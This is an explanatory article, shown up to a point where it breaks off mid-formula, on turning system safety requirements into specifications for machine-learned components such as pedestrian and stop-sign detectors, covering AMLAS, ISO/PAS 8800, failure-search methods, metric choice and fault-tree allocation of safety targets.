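# From system safety requirements to specifications for AI data, models and algorithms

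## What is being broken down, and why is it hard when part of the system is learned?

Cars, aircraft and medical devices increasingly contain parts built by machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI). An algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody programs the part line by line. Safety engineers, by contrast, start with what the whole machine must never do, such as drive into a person, and break that requirement into smaller ones until each describes something a team can build and test. They have long-established standards for doing this with conventional hardware and software, but their methods for learned parts are partial and mostly recent.

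One example is the car braking system in *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), which must brake for pedestrians and has only two parts. The pedestrian detector is a learned model that works on camera images. The braking controller is ordinary program code that applies the brakes when the detector reports someone too close.

### The terms

ISO (2022), the international standards body, defines a hazard for road vehicles as a potential source of harm that arises from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. The obvious hazard here is that the car keeps driving towards a person in the road. A less obvious one is that it brakes hard for no reason and the vehicle behind runs into it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers aim for the absence of "unreasonable" risk rather than zero risk, and ISO ties "unreasonable" to what society judges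 unacceptable in a given context.

A system safety requirement specifies what the whole system must or must not do to keep risk acceptable. An example is "the car shall not hit a pedestrian who crosses its path". No car could meet this requirement on every road in all weather, so it needs an operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, users) in which the system is meant to work. For this car, the domain might be city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h and no dense fog.

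The model is only the trained function that turns an image into "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The AI component is the model together with the processing before and after it, such as the rescaling of camera images or a rule that waits for several detections before it raises an alarm. Ganesh Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, makes the same distinction in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) and points out that model and component can score differently on the same metric. Requirements therefore come in layers. A component requirement is the AI component's share of the system safety requirement, and a model requirement is a measurable condition on the model alone. A data requirement is a condition on the training data, from which the algorithm builds the model, or on the test data, which developers hold back to measure the model on inputs it has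 not seen.

### Counting errors

Suppose developers run the detector on 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 contain a pedestrian. The counts are invented.

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 950 (true positives) | 50 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| No pedestrian present | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,000 |

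Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, and the miss rate is the remaining 5%. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 950 out of 1,040, or about 91%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 98.6%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that never reported anybody would still score 90%.

Misses contribute to the first hazard, collision, and false positives contribute to the second, needless braking. Developers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. The detector attaches a confidence score to each report, and lowering the score required for the system to act gives fewer misses but more false positives.

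Even recall is a weak guide to safety. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the University of York, warn that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation, because the relationship depends on the context of use. If 50 of the 1,000 pedestrians in the table are children, a detector with 95% recall could miss every child. A detector with the same recall could instead miss 50 people, each in a single image, and find them in the next image a fraction of a second later, which might harm nobody.

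### Down the hierarchy and up again

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the conventional process. Engineers identify hazards, assess the risk of each, decide on safeguards, and write safety requirements before they design and build the system. They draw this process as a V. On the descending side, they turn the system's requirements into requirements for its components, and then for individual pieces of hardware and code. On the ascending side, they test the pieces, then the components, then the whole system, each against the requirements for its level.

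For the example car, breaking down the requirement starts with a calculation (the figures are again invented). At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 m every second. If it can slow at 8 m/s², braking takes about 12 m. If half a second passes between the camera image and full brake pressure, the car travels another 7 m before then. The detector must therefore report a pedestrian while the person is still at least 19 m away, and the camera, detector, controller and brakes must together take no more than half a second. Engineers record each step with its justification. This record provides traceability, which means that anyone who later wants to change the 19 m can see which higher requirement it serves.

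The checks on the way up are verification and validation. Verification checks that a component or system meets its specification, while validation checks that it is fit for its purpose, in other words that the specification was the right one. A detector passes verification if it reaches its required recall on the agreed test images, but the car may still fail validation if those images contain no wheelchair users.

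Bennaceur and colleagues express the scheme's logic as D, S ⊨ R, a formula from the requirements researchers Zave and Jackson. It means that if the assumptions D about the world hold, a machine that behaves according to specification S satisfies requirement R. When a car hits someone, the machine may not have followed S, the assumptions in D may have been false, or S may never have been enough to ensure R.

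Conventional software fits this scheme well because its specification can be complete. One programmer can implement "If the detector reports a pedestrian within 19 m, command full braking within 50 milliseconds", and another can check the code against it. Pai explains that civil aviation sets safety targets for hardware, meaning upper limits on the probability of a hazardous event, but sets no numerical failure target for software. Instead, it prescribes how rigorously software must be developed, with stricter requirements where the consequences are worse. The reasoning is that software errors are mistakes, which should be found and removed.

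### What changes when a part is learned

The part of the requirement assigned to the detector contains the word "pedestrian", which nobody can define in terms of pixels, so nobody writes a definition. According to the National Academies, a conventional component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component's specification is its set of training examples.

Such a specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible image. Developers have to assume that the model behaves sensibly between the examples it has seen, and the National Academies note that this is inherently difficult to ensure for some learning algorithms. The examples also reflect the judgement of the people who labelled them, who must decide, for instance, whether a child on a scooter or someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which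 people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. The figure may not carry over to street scenes, but it suggests that part of the specification can change from one month to the next. The survey presents a partial specification as the realistic goal, with written constraints where engineers can state them and checks during operation to cover some of the rest.

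Some errors also remain however long the developers work. Distant or rain-blurred figures are ambiguous in the image itself. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, because that lowers the average error. Models also pick up accidental regularities. The National Academies mention a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. They conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that the system's design has to allow for this. A model requirement therefore has to specify how often the model must detect pedestrians, not just that it "shall detect pedestrians", and some other part of the system has to handle the remaining misses.

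The simulations by Bennaceur and colleagues show what this looks like in practice. They put YOLOv5, a widely used object detector trained on a general collection of photographs, into a driving simulator. With weather and clothing held fixed, it consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. A child on a crossing lies well inside any sensible operational design domain, so this was a true violation of the requirement. They then tried repairs at different levels:

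- **More data.** Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather. Retraining with only 50 examples of failures achieved almost nothing.
- **A different component around the same model.** Gentle braking from 30% confidence, rising to full braking above 85%, cut collisions with children from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) without any retraining.
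- **A larger model.** Its general accuracy score rose by 17%, but late braking persisted at short distances.

The paper attributes the late braking to the larger model's extra processing time. That is hard to believe, because the difference was 1.6 milliseconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h moves about 2 cm in that time. The percentages are also rough, because there were few runs (five per type of pedestrian in fog) and all were simulated. The more useful result is that engineers could fix the same requirement violation by changing either the data or the design around the model, so someone has to decide which of the two is responsible for meeting the requirement.

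### Wrong every time, yet a probability

Asking how often a learned model fails is puzzling, because a model that has stopped learning is deterministic and always gives the same answer for the same image. If it misses an image once, it will miss that image every time. Aviation practice has reserved probability calculations for a different kind of failure, one that happens at an unpredictable moment, such as a relay burning out.

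Pai's answer is that the randomness lies in the inputs. Let Pr(x) be the probability that input x turns up in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The model's probability of failure is then

Pr(failure) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x), summed over all possible inputs x.

Each e(x) is fixed, but the sum behaves as a long-run failure frequency. Suppose a detector always misses children who step out from behind parked vans and never misses anyone else. If such scenes make up 2% of encounters with pedestrians, its failure probability per encounter is 2%. If the same car moves to a district full of schools, where such scenes make up 10% of encounters, the failure probability rises to 10%, although the software has not changed.

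An error rate depends on both the model and its environment, and it holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same. This is one reason the operational design domain matters so much, and why a useful description of it has to include which conditions can occur and how often.

The treatment's second weakness is its assumption that misses on different images are independent. Under that assumption, a miss rate of 5% per image gives a 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, chance of two misses in a row. But consecutive video images are nearly identical, so a deterministic model that misses one will probably miss the next. Pai concedes that the images are not independent and defends the assumption only for setting requirements. Tests of whether the finished component meets those requirements must use realistic, correlated sequences.

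### Dangerous with nothing broken

A system can miss a child even when its hardware works and its code does exactly what its developers intended. Safety engineers distinguish a fault, where something in the system is broken or wrongly built, from a functional insufficiency, a hazardous limit of performance or specification that exists even though nothing is broken. The insufficiency causes harm when a particular feature of the situation, called a triggering condition, exposes it. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different countermeasures.

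Cars on sale behave this way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars in the US, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit test track. According to its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, much like those on road workers' clothing. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. With the dummy in white, the Honda cut its speed by 95% under weak crosswalk lighting but by only 62% when the lighting was twice as strong. IIHS reported no fault in any of the cars and could not explain the results, so they do not prove that a learned model was responsible. *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025), from the American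 motoring association AAA, reports that newer cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions, up from none in 2019, though high-visibility clothing still sometimes interfered with detection.

The road-vehicle standards follow the same division. ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) uses the V-model as its reference process and covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022) covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies in a vehicle's AI elements.

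### What the York survey found missing

Shahbeigi and Hawkins reviewed published methods for writing safety requirements for learned components and found gaps at nearly every layer. Robustness, which means meeting a performance requirement across the whole stated range of conditions and not only on average, has no agreed formal definition. Authors ask for "sufficient" or "complete" data without saying what to compare it with, and the survey found only one framework that supplies a benchmark. It also found hardly any concrete solutions for traceability. One method links its diagrams in a matrix but does not explain why they are linked, and frequent retraining weakens any links a team has made.

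Two guidance documents from York, SACE for whole autonomous systems and AMLAS for their learned components, set out what developers need to demonstrate. According to the survey, neither explains in detail how to write a good requirement for a learned component or how to show that it preserves the intent of the requirement above it. Hawkins is the lead author of both, which gives the criticism some weight. The survey suggests attaching a "satisfaction argument" to each link between requirements, a written reason why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. Pai, writing a few months later, identifies a gap that the survey also does not address, which is how to turn a system's safety target into a number that the model must reach.

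## What steps lead from a hazard to requirements that a model developer can use?

Two published procedures cover most of the steps from a hazard to a trained model. The first is AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage method for learned components, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The second is the set of clauses in ISO/PAS 8800 on deriving safety requirements, which apply only to road vehicles. Both have been demonstrated on the same example, a camera-based detector of stop signs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to it, and *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body BSI, applies ISO/PAS 8800.

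### Hazards and allocation

Neither procedure includes the hazard analysis. The ISO procedure leaves it to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. AMLAS takes the system safety requirements and the acceptable level of risk as inputs, which domain experts or regulators must supply.

The hazard analysis has to identify which wrong outputs of the learned component could lead to each hazard, because the later steps depend on this. The stop-sign detector has three types of wrong output that matter. If it misses a sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that does not exist, the car brakes unnecessarily and the vehicle behind may hit it. If it reports the wrong location for a real sign, a car on a motorway may stop for a sign that applies only to the exit road.

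Engineers then decide how much responsibility for preventing these errors to assign to the AI component. A map combined with GPS can indicate where stop signs should be, and in some systems a person checks the output. Hawkins and colleagues let engineers demand less of the component when it has such help, but want them to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

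At this point the component requirement should not mention machine learning. One example is that when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. A team could give this requirement unchanged to a supplier who planned to use radar and ordinary code.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Each stage ends with a written argument. Together these arguments form the component's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is acceptably safe in a stated context.

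| Stage | Input | Output | What the team has to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Component requirements | That they control the component's contribution to each hazard |
| 2. Requirements | Component requirements | Model requirements and the results of validating them | That they preserve the intent of the component requirements |
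| 3. Data | Model requirements | Data requirements; separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | That data of this kind can produce a model that meets its requirements |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements, development data, internal test data | A model, a log of development decisions, internal test results | The type of model, its parameters and the way the team trained it |
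| 5. Verification | Model, model requirements, verification data | Test results and, where feasible, mathematical proofs | That the test data are sufficient and the verification is independent of development |
| 6. Deployment | Model, system and environment descriptions, details of the target hardware | A log of assumptions and the results of integration tests | That the component still meets its requirements in the real system |

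Stage 2 of AMLAS translates safety requirements into requirements that a model developer can use. It requires at least one requirement on the model's performance and one on its robustness, both concerning outputs that the hazard analysis found to be safety-related. For the pedestrian crossing, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the component should locate a feature to within 5 pixels and recognise the presence of people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The accuracy figure is a poor choice, because a component that never reports anybody would reach it if 93% of the test images showed an empty crossing.

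The argument in the guidance explicitly assumes that the system safety requirements are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 demands

The ISO process starts from the component requirements and a definition of the input space, which is the range of inputs the AI component may receive. Hawkins divides that definition into the operational design domain and the technical format of the inputs, such as image size and resolution. Developers have to produce a refined definition of the input space, a set of AI safety requirements, and a list of known insufficiencies and where in the input space they occur.

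Every refined requirement needs a recorded origin. Developers may trace it upwards to a component requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or they may trace it to a triggering condition or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. A team that finds its detector fails in low sun can therefore write a requirement for that condition, even if it appears in no vehicle-level document.

Developers must also justify that the refined requirements are "reasonable" to ensure that the component requirements hold, or to prevent or mitigate insufficiencies. "Reasonable" is a weaker word than "sufficient", which describes the overall objective of the same part of the process. ISO's document has a subclause on metrics and thresholds, but each project has to justify its own numbers. ISO explains that applications differ too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for it to set detailed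 requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk.

### Three component requirements for a stop sign

In the BSI example, the analysis begins with how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting that figure by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. Engineers then combine that figure with the number of stop signs the car will encounter in 1,000 miles to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

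The camera captures each sign in many frames, though, so the engineers also have to know how many detections the decision-making software needs before it acts. Finally, they use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to work out how far away detection has to start. Neither publication gives values for any of these quantities, so readers can't recompute the results. But the 80 m distance looks plausible, since a car travelling at about 74 km/h could stop within it by braking at a gentle 3 m/s² after a half-second delay.

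Hawkins arrives at three component requirements:

- **Missed signs.** The component shall detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 m.
- **False signs.** Where no stop sign exists, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **Position.** The component shall detect stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

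The wording on missed signs has the same gap as any recall figure. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector can comply even if it misses one sign in twenty in every frame where that sign appears, and the car will drive through the junction at that sign.

The wording on false signs is ambiguous. It might ban only false detections made with more than 99% confidence, in which case a detector that repeatedly reported nonexistent signs at 98% confidence would comply. Paterson and colleagues instead require the probability of a false detection to be below 1% in each frame. At ten frames per second, that still permits up to 360 false detections an hour, so it is safe only if the decision-making software ignores isolated ones.

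### From three requirements to one number

The model requirement uses mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for object detectors, which mark each object with a rectangular box. To calculate mAP, developers first check whether each predicted box is correct, meaning that its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

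They then rank the detector's reports from the most to the least confident and recalculate precision and recall after each one. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for recall r from 0 to 1,

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The "mean" in mAP is usually an average over types of object, and sometimes over several IoU thresholds as well.

Hawkins required the model to reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs, choosing mAP because it reflects recall, precision and location together. A robustness requirement applies the same threshold across stated ranges of rain, fog and other conditions. The data requirements follow from these two requirements.

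We can test that step with the invented results below. Two detectors each process 1,000 frames that each contain one stop sign within 80 m, and 9,000 frames that contain none. Detector A finds 90% of the signs, never finds the rest, and makes no false reports. Detector B finds more signs but makes some false reports, which are spread evenly through its confidence ranking.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
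|---|---|---|
| Signs found, of 1,000 | 900 | 970 |
| False reports, in 9,000 frames | 0 | 84 |
| Average precision | 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.90 | 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.89 |
| Model requirement (at least 0.90) | Met | Broken |
| Signs detected in 95% of frames | Broken | Met |
| False detections in under 1% of frames | Met (0%) | Met (0.9%) |

Detector A reaches the required average precision of 0.90 but misses twice as many frames as the component requirement allows. Detector B meets both component requirements on detection, even though its average precision is below 0.90. Leaving position aside, an average precision of 0.90 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to meet the component requirements.

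Requiring a higher average precision would only partly help. Precision cannot exceed 1, so average precision cannot exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. A score of 0.95 therefore guarantees that the detector can find at least 95% of the signs, but perhaps only at a confidence setting so low that false reports far outnumber true ones. Average precision covers every confidence setting, whereas the car uses only one, and a detector with a nearly perfect score will still miss signs if engineers set the confidence required for action too high.

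Averaging over types of sign would hide even more. The BSI example uses images of 43 types, so a detector that scored 0.93 on 42 of them and never found a stop sign would still have an mAP of 0.91. Hawkins avoids this by applying the requirement to stop signs alone. The score also doesn't reflect the consequences of an error. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, but both count as one error.

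Position is harder still, because IoU measures overlap in the image and the requirement is in metres. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance only from the size of its box. At 80 m, a box 1.5% too small in width and height puts the sign 1.2 m too far away, so meeting the position requirement would take an IoU of about 0.97. At 10 m, an IoU of 0.80 would be enough. The figures would differ for a car with other distance sensors, but a fixed IoU threshold cannot replace a fixed limit on distance error unless someone shows how the two relate.

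Hawkins does not present 0.90 as established. The BSI report cautions that developers need to understand how the three measures combine in a composite metric and to justify the threshold against all three component requirements. For position, it suggests showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2 m limit. This check is the wrong way round. It would show that the model requirement is no stricter than necessary, but safety depends on showing that any detector that breaks the 1.2 m limit also fails the model requirement.

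In the braking simulations by Bennaceur and colleagues, the larger detector had a higher mAP, but late braking persisted. This result offers some experimental support for the distrust of composite scores such as mAP.

An alternative is to keep separate model requirements for recall, false reports and position, all measured at the confidence setting the car will use. Paterson and colleagues come close to this when they compare false negatives and false positives separately to choose between finished models. They also write that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance, and they list precise metrics for model requirements among the open questions. The original AMLAS guidance warned in 2021 that relying too much on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but then behave in unintended ways.

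### Validating the translation

AMLAS treats validating the model requirements as a separate activity, which a team can carry out before training any model. The usual methods are expert review and simulation. A reviewer could find the conflict between 90% and 95% by hand.

For a simulation, engineers build a system that meets the model requirements, run it through operational scenarios and observe the outcomes. In the stop-sign case, they could take a perfect detector, make it miss 10% of frames, and see whether the car still stops. The result would depend on which frames it missed. If it missed every tenth frame, the car would probably stop every time, but if it missed all the frames of every tenth sign, the car would fail to stop at one sign in ten. Average precision would be 0.90 in both cases. The simulation is therefore useful only if its errors occur in realistic patterns, and at this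 stage engineers don't yet have a model to learn those patterns from.

The team must also record which component requirements the model requirements do not fully cover. Response time is the standard example, because it depends on the hardware as well as the model. Such requirements go back to the system safety engineers and must be tested on the integrated component.

### When the model falls short

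Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the AI component does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them in only part of the input space. AMLAS similarly requires developers to analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and send the results back to the system-level safety assessment, which may change the risk rating of a hazard.

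Hawkins works through the example of fog. The chosen model keeps its mAP at 0.9 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test method's scale. Paterson and colleagues describe the corresponding graph as illustrative, and 0.5 is not a visibility in metres, so someone still has to relate it to real fog. If fog on the car's routes gets thicker than that, the developers can collect more foggy images or change the design. They can also renegotiate the requirement so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. The car then has to recognise when the fog is too thick, which adds a requirement for a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks inputs or outputs during use and triggers a safe response.

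Feedback after release can also reveal hazards that the designers did not list. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Its use in clinics revealed that it could correctly classify a case as positive but mark too little of the tissue on its map. This discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis, which had not included that hazard.

### Starting from failures

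AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 mostly work down from hazards that someone has already identified. REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn), the framework behind the braking simulations of Bennaceur and colleagues, works from observed failures. The team begins with rough requirements and an early version of the system, then repeats three steps.

The team first searches for failures. It writes a grammar that defines the possible combinations of people, surroundings and behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm uses this grammar to generate scenarios and favours those that end in a collision, late braking or needless braking. The team discards failures that occur outside the operational design domain.

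Next, the team groups the remaining failures and identifies the condition behind each group, which it calls an obstacle. In the braking example, the three obstacles were the small apparent size of children, poor contrast between a person and the background, and fog.

In the third step, the team repairs the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements, and starts searching again. Besides the extra training and cautious braking described earlier, the researchers changed the model and its confidence thresholds, which led to fewer missed children but more needless braking. Finally, they rewrote the requirements to specify visibility limits, delay and confidence thresholds, and the level of braking guaranteed when the detector's confidence is low.

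A search like this can expose a problem that nobody wrote down, but it does not show how rare a failure has to be. The study's braking requirement is that the car shall avoid collisions with pedestrians. It does not specify an acceptable collision rate, so the framework offered no criterion for deciding whether the collisions that remained under cautious braking were acceptable. That criterion has to come from a safety target, the starting point for the top-down procedures.

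Developers can also make a failure stop counting, without changing the car, by declaring the conditions that caused it out of scope. This improves safety only if the car stays out of those conditions. The researchers judged 50% fog plausible in normal use, so they treated the missed pedestrians as a real violation. Retraining raised successful braking in that fog from 0% to 100%.

Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds only what the grammar can express, and that repeated repairs may never produce a stable set of requirements. The study involved no outside stakeholders or practising engineers and did not compare REAL with another process. The two routes are compatible, since ISO/PAS 8800 lets developers trace a requirement to the cause of an insufficiency as well as to a higher-level requirement.

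### Nine requirements for a geofence

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives another derivation based on ISO/PAS 8800. Its example is a car that allows hands-off driving only on certain motorways. A perception component checks that the car is inside this permitted area, or geofence. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road close to a motorway and the component wrongly places it on the motorway. The system then offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

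The risk assessment under ISO 26262 assigned no special integrity requirements, because the driver remains responsible. An analysis under ISO 21448 still called for further assessment, because the possible injuries are severe and drivers cannot always prevent them. From one system requirement, that the car shall use diverse sensing to stay within its domain, the paper derives nine in six steps:

1. State the system requirement.
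2. Apply general properties of safe AI: robustness, reliability and even performance across regions.
3. Add requirements from a safety analysis. If confidence that the car is inside the geofence falls below 0.80, for example, the system must request a safe state within 100 ms.
4. Add requirements for known weaknesses, such as a calibration check every ten minutes.
5. Add measures on board and off board, such as a map update every 24 hours.
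6. Consolidate the list.

The steps are easy to follow, and a reader can see where each requirement comes from. But Abbaspour and colleagues state the thresholds without deriving them, and they call the example a proof of concept.

One requirement is that at least 99% of classifications are correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, there are 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit allows 1,800 errors and the second allows one. The limits could be compatible if "one false classification" meant one uninterrupted run of errors. But the car could then offer hands-off driving on the wrong road for six minutes, the length of 1,800 consecutive errors, and still meet the requirement. The 0.80 confidence threshold would not prevent this if the wrong classifications had confidence scores above it.

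The paper describes how to connect such numbers to risk. Engineers would measure the component's performance in many scenarios, estimate the resulting rate of harmful events, compare it with a target such as one per million kilometres, and tighten the thresholds if the rate was too high. The paper does not carry out this calculation for the geofence.

### Standards in preparation

More detailed rules for road vehicles are some way off. ISO abandoned its proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, the planned ISO/PAS 8800-2, on 16 March 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered an apparent replacement, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, as a project for a full International Standard, together with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on vocabulary and concepts. The new Part 2 will contain general requirements that do not depend on the type of AI, and ISO intends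 later parts to refine them for particular methods such as machine learning.

Two supporting technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, have been under way since 2 June 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. Judging by its title, the second is more likely to include guidance on thresholds such as 0.90.

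## How is a system's safety target divided among its parts?

No calculation connects the 0.90 required of the stop-sign detector, or the 0.80 in the geofence example, to an acceptable amount of harm. One would have to start from a safety target for the whole vehicle, which engineers often take from accident statistics. In an example from *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), human driving leads to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. An automated car that is meant to be safer must cause fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries and deaths combined per hour, or fewer than one in about 6.7 million hours.

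The system's safety target limits injuries per hour, but developers of a pedestrian detector count the pedestrians it misses. Engineers therefore convert the hourly limit into a limit per dangerous situation, then divide that limit among the parts.

### From hours to encounters

A detector can miss a pedestrian only when one is there, so the calculation needs the exposure, which is how often the dangerous situation arises. Werling and colleagues multiply four quantities:

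Harm per hour = encounters per hour × P(failure in an encounter) × P(collision after a failure) × P(injury after a collision)

Suppose the example car may seriously injure a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Someone steps into its path every 10 hours on average. If the car fails to brake, half of these people jump clear, and 40% of the collisions cause a serious injury. All these figures are invented. The car may then fail to brake in at most

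10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 5 × 10⁻⁶

of encounters, or 1 in 200,000. In a district where someone steps out every hour, the limit would be 1 in 2 million.

Some failures can happen without an encounter. A lane-keeping function works continuously, and the car may leave its lane whenever the function fails, so the limit on its failures remains a rate per hour. Needless braking can also happen at any time.

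*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar chain of probabilities to an annex of ISO 21448 and repeats two warnings from earlier work. If several kinds of hazardous behaviour lead to the same harm, engineers must add up each one's contribution. The probabilities can also depend on the system itself. For example, a car that follows others closely gets into more emergencies than one that keeps its distance, so exposure figures from one car may be wrong for another.

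### Dividing the limit with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the event, and their probabilities roughly add up if they are small. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the event, and their probabilities multiply only if the causes are independent.

For the example car, suppose engineers add a radar to the camera, and either sensor can trigger the brakes. One possible division is:

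| Event in an encounter | Causes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Car fails to brake | Any of the next three events (OR) | 5 in a million |
| Neither sensor reports the pedestrian in time | Camera and radar both miss (AND) | 4 in a million |
| Controller gives no braking command | Not divided further | 0.2 in a million |
| Brakes do not respond | Not divided further | 0.8 in a million |
| Camera component misses the pedestrian | Not divided further | 2 in 1,000 |
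| Radar component misses the pedestrian | Not divided further | 2 in 1,000 |

The camera component's limit is 400 times looser than the whole car's because 0.002 × 0.002 is 4 in a million. The tree allows any limits that combine to 5 in a million. Here the engineers gave most of the allowance to perception because it is the hardest part to improve.

Manufacturers usually state hardware failure rates per hour, so the brakes' per-encounter limit must also be converted to an hourly rate. If a self-test runs every two hours and detects any brake fault, a fault has been present for one hour on average when the test finds it. A limit of 0.8 in a million per encounter then allows 0.8 faults per million hours.

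### BMW's framework

Werling and colleagues describe how BMW built the safety case for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away but must take over when asked. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so outsiders can check the method but not the car's safety.

The paper argues that existing standards leave out the step this method supplies. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken the vehicle-level target down into error rates and assigned them to the AI component. It relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for this, but ISO 21448 is vague about how to do it for Level 3 and above. The gap matters less at lower levels, because an attentive driver can correct many errors. The BSI stop-sign example fits this criticism because it never quantifies acceptable misses.

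BMW's process begins with hazard scenarios, which are traffic situations that could end in harm if the car behaved wrongly. Engineers describe each one only by what affects the consequences. They leave out rain, for example, if it makes late braking more likely but does not change what happens once the car brakes late. This keeps the list manageable, and causes come in later. For each scenario, the engineers then have three choices:

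- **Accept the risk.** A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead has an estimated rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if the car never reacted and one collision in ten caused severe injury, the result would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which the authors accept.
- **Change the product.** For automatic lane changes, the required failure rate looked unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so in the example the engineers drop the feature.
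- **Write a safety requirement.** In stop-and-go traffic, the vehicle ahead may swerve around a car that has stopped halfway into the lane. The BMW must then brake for it.

The paper applies the whole process to the blocked lane. Fleet data suggest one such encounter every 50 hours. If the car does not react, a collision is certain, and one in ten collisions is fatal. The target for this scenario is at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the total for human drivers in the paper's example. The car may therefore fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or 1 in 2 million. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2 million staged encounters without a failure.

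### Three sensors and a vote

The proposed design avoids this with three channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Each channel has its own detection software, and the car makes an emergency stop when at least two channels send a stop request.

To show what the vote achieves, Werling and colleagues imagine 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians in which the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. They estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), because zero misses in 1,000 encounters does not prove a miss rate of zero. This formula comes from treating every possible miss rate as equally likely before the test. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002.

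The vote fails when at least two sensors miss. If the misses are independent, the probability is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

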